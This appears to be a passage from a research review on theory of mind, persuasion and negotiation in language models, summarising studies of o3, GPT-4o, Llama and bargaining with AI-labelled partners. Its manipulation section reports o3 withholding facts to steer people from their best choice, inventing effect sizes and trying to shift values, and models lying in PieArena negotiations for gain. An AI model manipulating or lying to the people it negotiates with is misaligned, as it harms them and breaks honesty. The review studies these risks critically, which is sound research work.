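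Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target starts out preferring C, and would prefer B if it knew everything. It chooses A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn certain others. The persuader therefore has to ask what the target knows and likes, then reveal the right facts and hold back the rest. A persuader who revealed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of the time.

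In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything and responded only to facts. People played the target in the other two experiments, with assigned preferences in the second and their own in the third. The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In half the conditions, the researchers told the persuader what the target knew and valued. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

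| Target | Persuader | Had to find out | Was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did excellently when told the target's mental state but no better than chance when it had to find it out. When they had to find it out, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. In one transcript, o3 opened by saying that a proposal would speed up development and increase public trust, which it presented as benefits. Only several messages later did it ask about the target's preferences and learn that the target disliked both effects.

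With human targets, o3 did much better while asking even fewer questions. When it had to find out the assigned preferences, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and won 51% of the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games.

Part of the explanation is that people were more cooperative than the program. They volunteered what they wanted to know, and when two proposals looked equally good they could go along with the persuader, whereas the program kept its earlier choice. People don't seem to have been careless, since by their assigned preferences their choices were better than the program's would have been in 19% of games and never worse.

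The results with people are less certain than they look in the table. When persuaders had to find out the target's mental state, o3's lead over human persuaders was not significant in either experiment with human targets. The researchers also excluded about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third, because the target's first choice didn't fit the preferences on record. The 94% figure is based on just 18 games. When the researchers restored the excluded games from the third experiment, o3 still beat people who had the same information, but its improvement from being told the target's mental state was no longer significant.

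The results against the program suggest that, for a negotiator, obtaining information about a partner and using it are separate skills. A first-order prompt only has a proposer write down a guess about the responder. If negotiating models behave like o3, they may act on that guess without checking it.

This inference has several weak points. The program was unusually unhelpful, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed because of poor planning or memory rather than poor theory of mind. They did not test o3 with and without an instruction to reason about the target, and newer models may generate better questions. Agreeing with a persuader is also easier than accepting $2 while the proposer keeps $8. The human targets gave up no money, so they might not be as cooperative when bargaining.

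### From static tests to live conversation

Researchers often measure theory of mind with questions about short stories. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether methods that raise scores on such tests also make models better to talk to. The methods were a prompt to take the user's perspective, a prompt to anticipate the user's needs and next questions, fine-tuning on theory-of-mind stories, and reinforcement learning. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, but only Llama received reinforcement learning.

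The gains on static tests were mostly modest. On one set of stories, the two prompts and fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to 51–52%, and Llama's from 34% to 38–39%. But on another set, reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy from 61% to 81%.

In practical tasks with simulated users, however, none of the methods significantly improved results in mathematics, physics, moral reasoning, coding or document editing. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's physics score from 74.8% to 68.2%. In simulated counselling and emotional support, both prompts significantly raised GPT-4o's overall scores, but by at most 0.21 points out of 10.

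The researchers then recruited 100 people, half for each model. Each participant chose a topic, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and discussed it with the model for three rounds. In every round they ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of the model, and the conversation continued from their favourite. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), GPT-4o's average rank was 2.43 with the perspective-taking prompt and 2.53 unmodified. Participants hardly agreed on which version was best, and the differences in rank were not significant for either model.

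Gong and colleagues had enough participants to detect weak agreement, but could have missed a very small preference. Their design also allowed a reply from one version to follow a reply from another, so it tested single replies more than the ability to build an understanding of someone over a whole conversation.

Some participants complained that the models went straight to solutions without asking about their situation, or repeated advice that participants had already tried. These comments suggest that the models, like o3, didn't ask enough questions.

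The findings apply only indirectly to bargaining, since someone seeking support and the model helping them want the same thing. The practical tasks are more like negotiation because they have measurable results, but Gong and colleagues tested those only with simulated users.

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measured results with real people, who worked with a language-model agent on a shared task in real time. Giving the agent a theory-of-mind capability did not significantly change the team's performance, but people felt that it understood them better. Galinsky and colleagues found a similar mismatch between people's feelings and their results in the gas-station negotiation, so how understood a person feels is a poor measure of the deal.

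A much smaller persuasion test had a more favourable result. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), six volunteers talked to an 8-billion-parameter model with a theory-of-mind procedure and to GPT-5 with either basic or step-by-step instructions. Five graduate students judged the conversations and preferred the smaller model on most measures, including persuasion. But these were outside judges' opinions, and six volunteers are too few to show how people in general would respond.

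### How people treat a partner they believe is an AI

People may also bargain differently simply because they think their partner is a machine. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people bargaining in groups of three. Each group divided 12 points per round, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The researchers labelled some players as AI, but people made every decision.

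In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. The earnings gap remained in deals that all three players accepted. It was also about the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting independently or on a person's behalf.

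A model could therefore copy human bargaining perfectly and still get worse offers than a person would. To predict its partner well, it would need information about how people treat machines, which records of people bargaining with one another don't contain. The experiment can't show whether people expected an AI to accept less or felt it deserved less. It also doesn't measure how often people refuse an AI's offer in an ultimatum game, where a third player can't replace either side.

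People may also hold a model to a different standard of fairness. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies this by having people judge the offers a model could make when it divides $10 on someone's behalf in an ultimatum game. These judgments would be a more direct standard for a negotiating agent than the average offer between two students.

### Manipulation

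Predicting a partner accurately can help a negotiator exploit them as well as treat them fairly, and the persuasion game rewards a form of exploitation. When preferences were assigned, a fully informed target would always have chosen a different proposal from the one the persuader wanted. So a persuader who won had kept the target from its best choice, usually by leaving out information. Even a misled target could end up better off than with its initial choice.

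In the third experiment, persuaders could also try to change what people valued. Moore and colleagues think this happened, because people chose the persuader's proposal far more often than the facts and their stated preferences would predict. They point to a conversation in which o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. In another conversation, where the target was the program, o3 called one effect a "10-point swing" and put others at about three points, although the game specified only whether each effect was an increase or a decrease.

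A model with poor theory of mind may still be able to manipulate people, since o3 persuaded them while asking them very little. Detailed information about a person may make a model more persuasive. The 94% success rate came from games in which o3 could see the target's survey answers, but the evidence that this information caused the improvement is weak.

Lying was also associated with better results for the liar in *PieArena*'s negotiations between models. A negotiator that told one more lie per message than its opponent captured about three percentage points more of the surplus, according to ratings by another model. The private routine had no consistent effect on honesty. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 0.27 to 0.19 lies per message but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.33 to 0.46. GPT-5's rate fell from 0.29 to 0.13 when price was the only issue and rose from 0.20 to 0.29 when there were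 several issues.

Training can also have side effects. In Gong and colleagues' simulated counselling sessions, reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind problems lowered Llama's ethics score from 5.85 to 5.50. The prompt to anticipate users' needs raised GPT-4o's score from 6.24 to 6.42. These scores don't measure manipulation in a negotiation. A more direct test would be to wait until people have made a deal, show them everything the agent knew, and ask whether they would still accept the deal.
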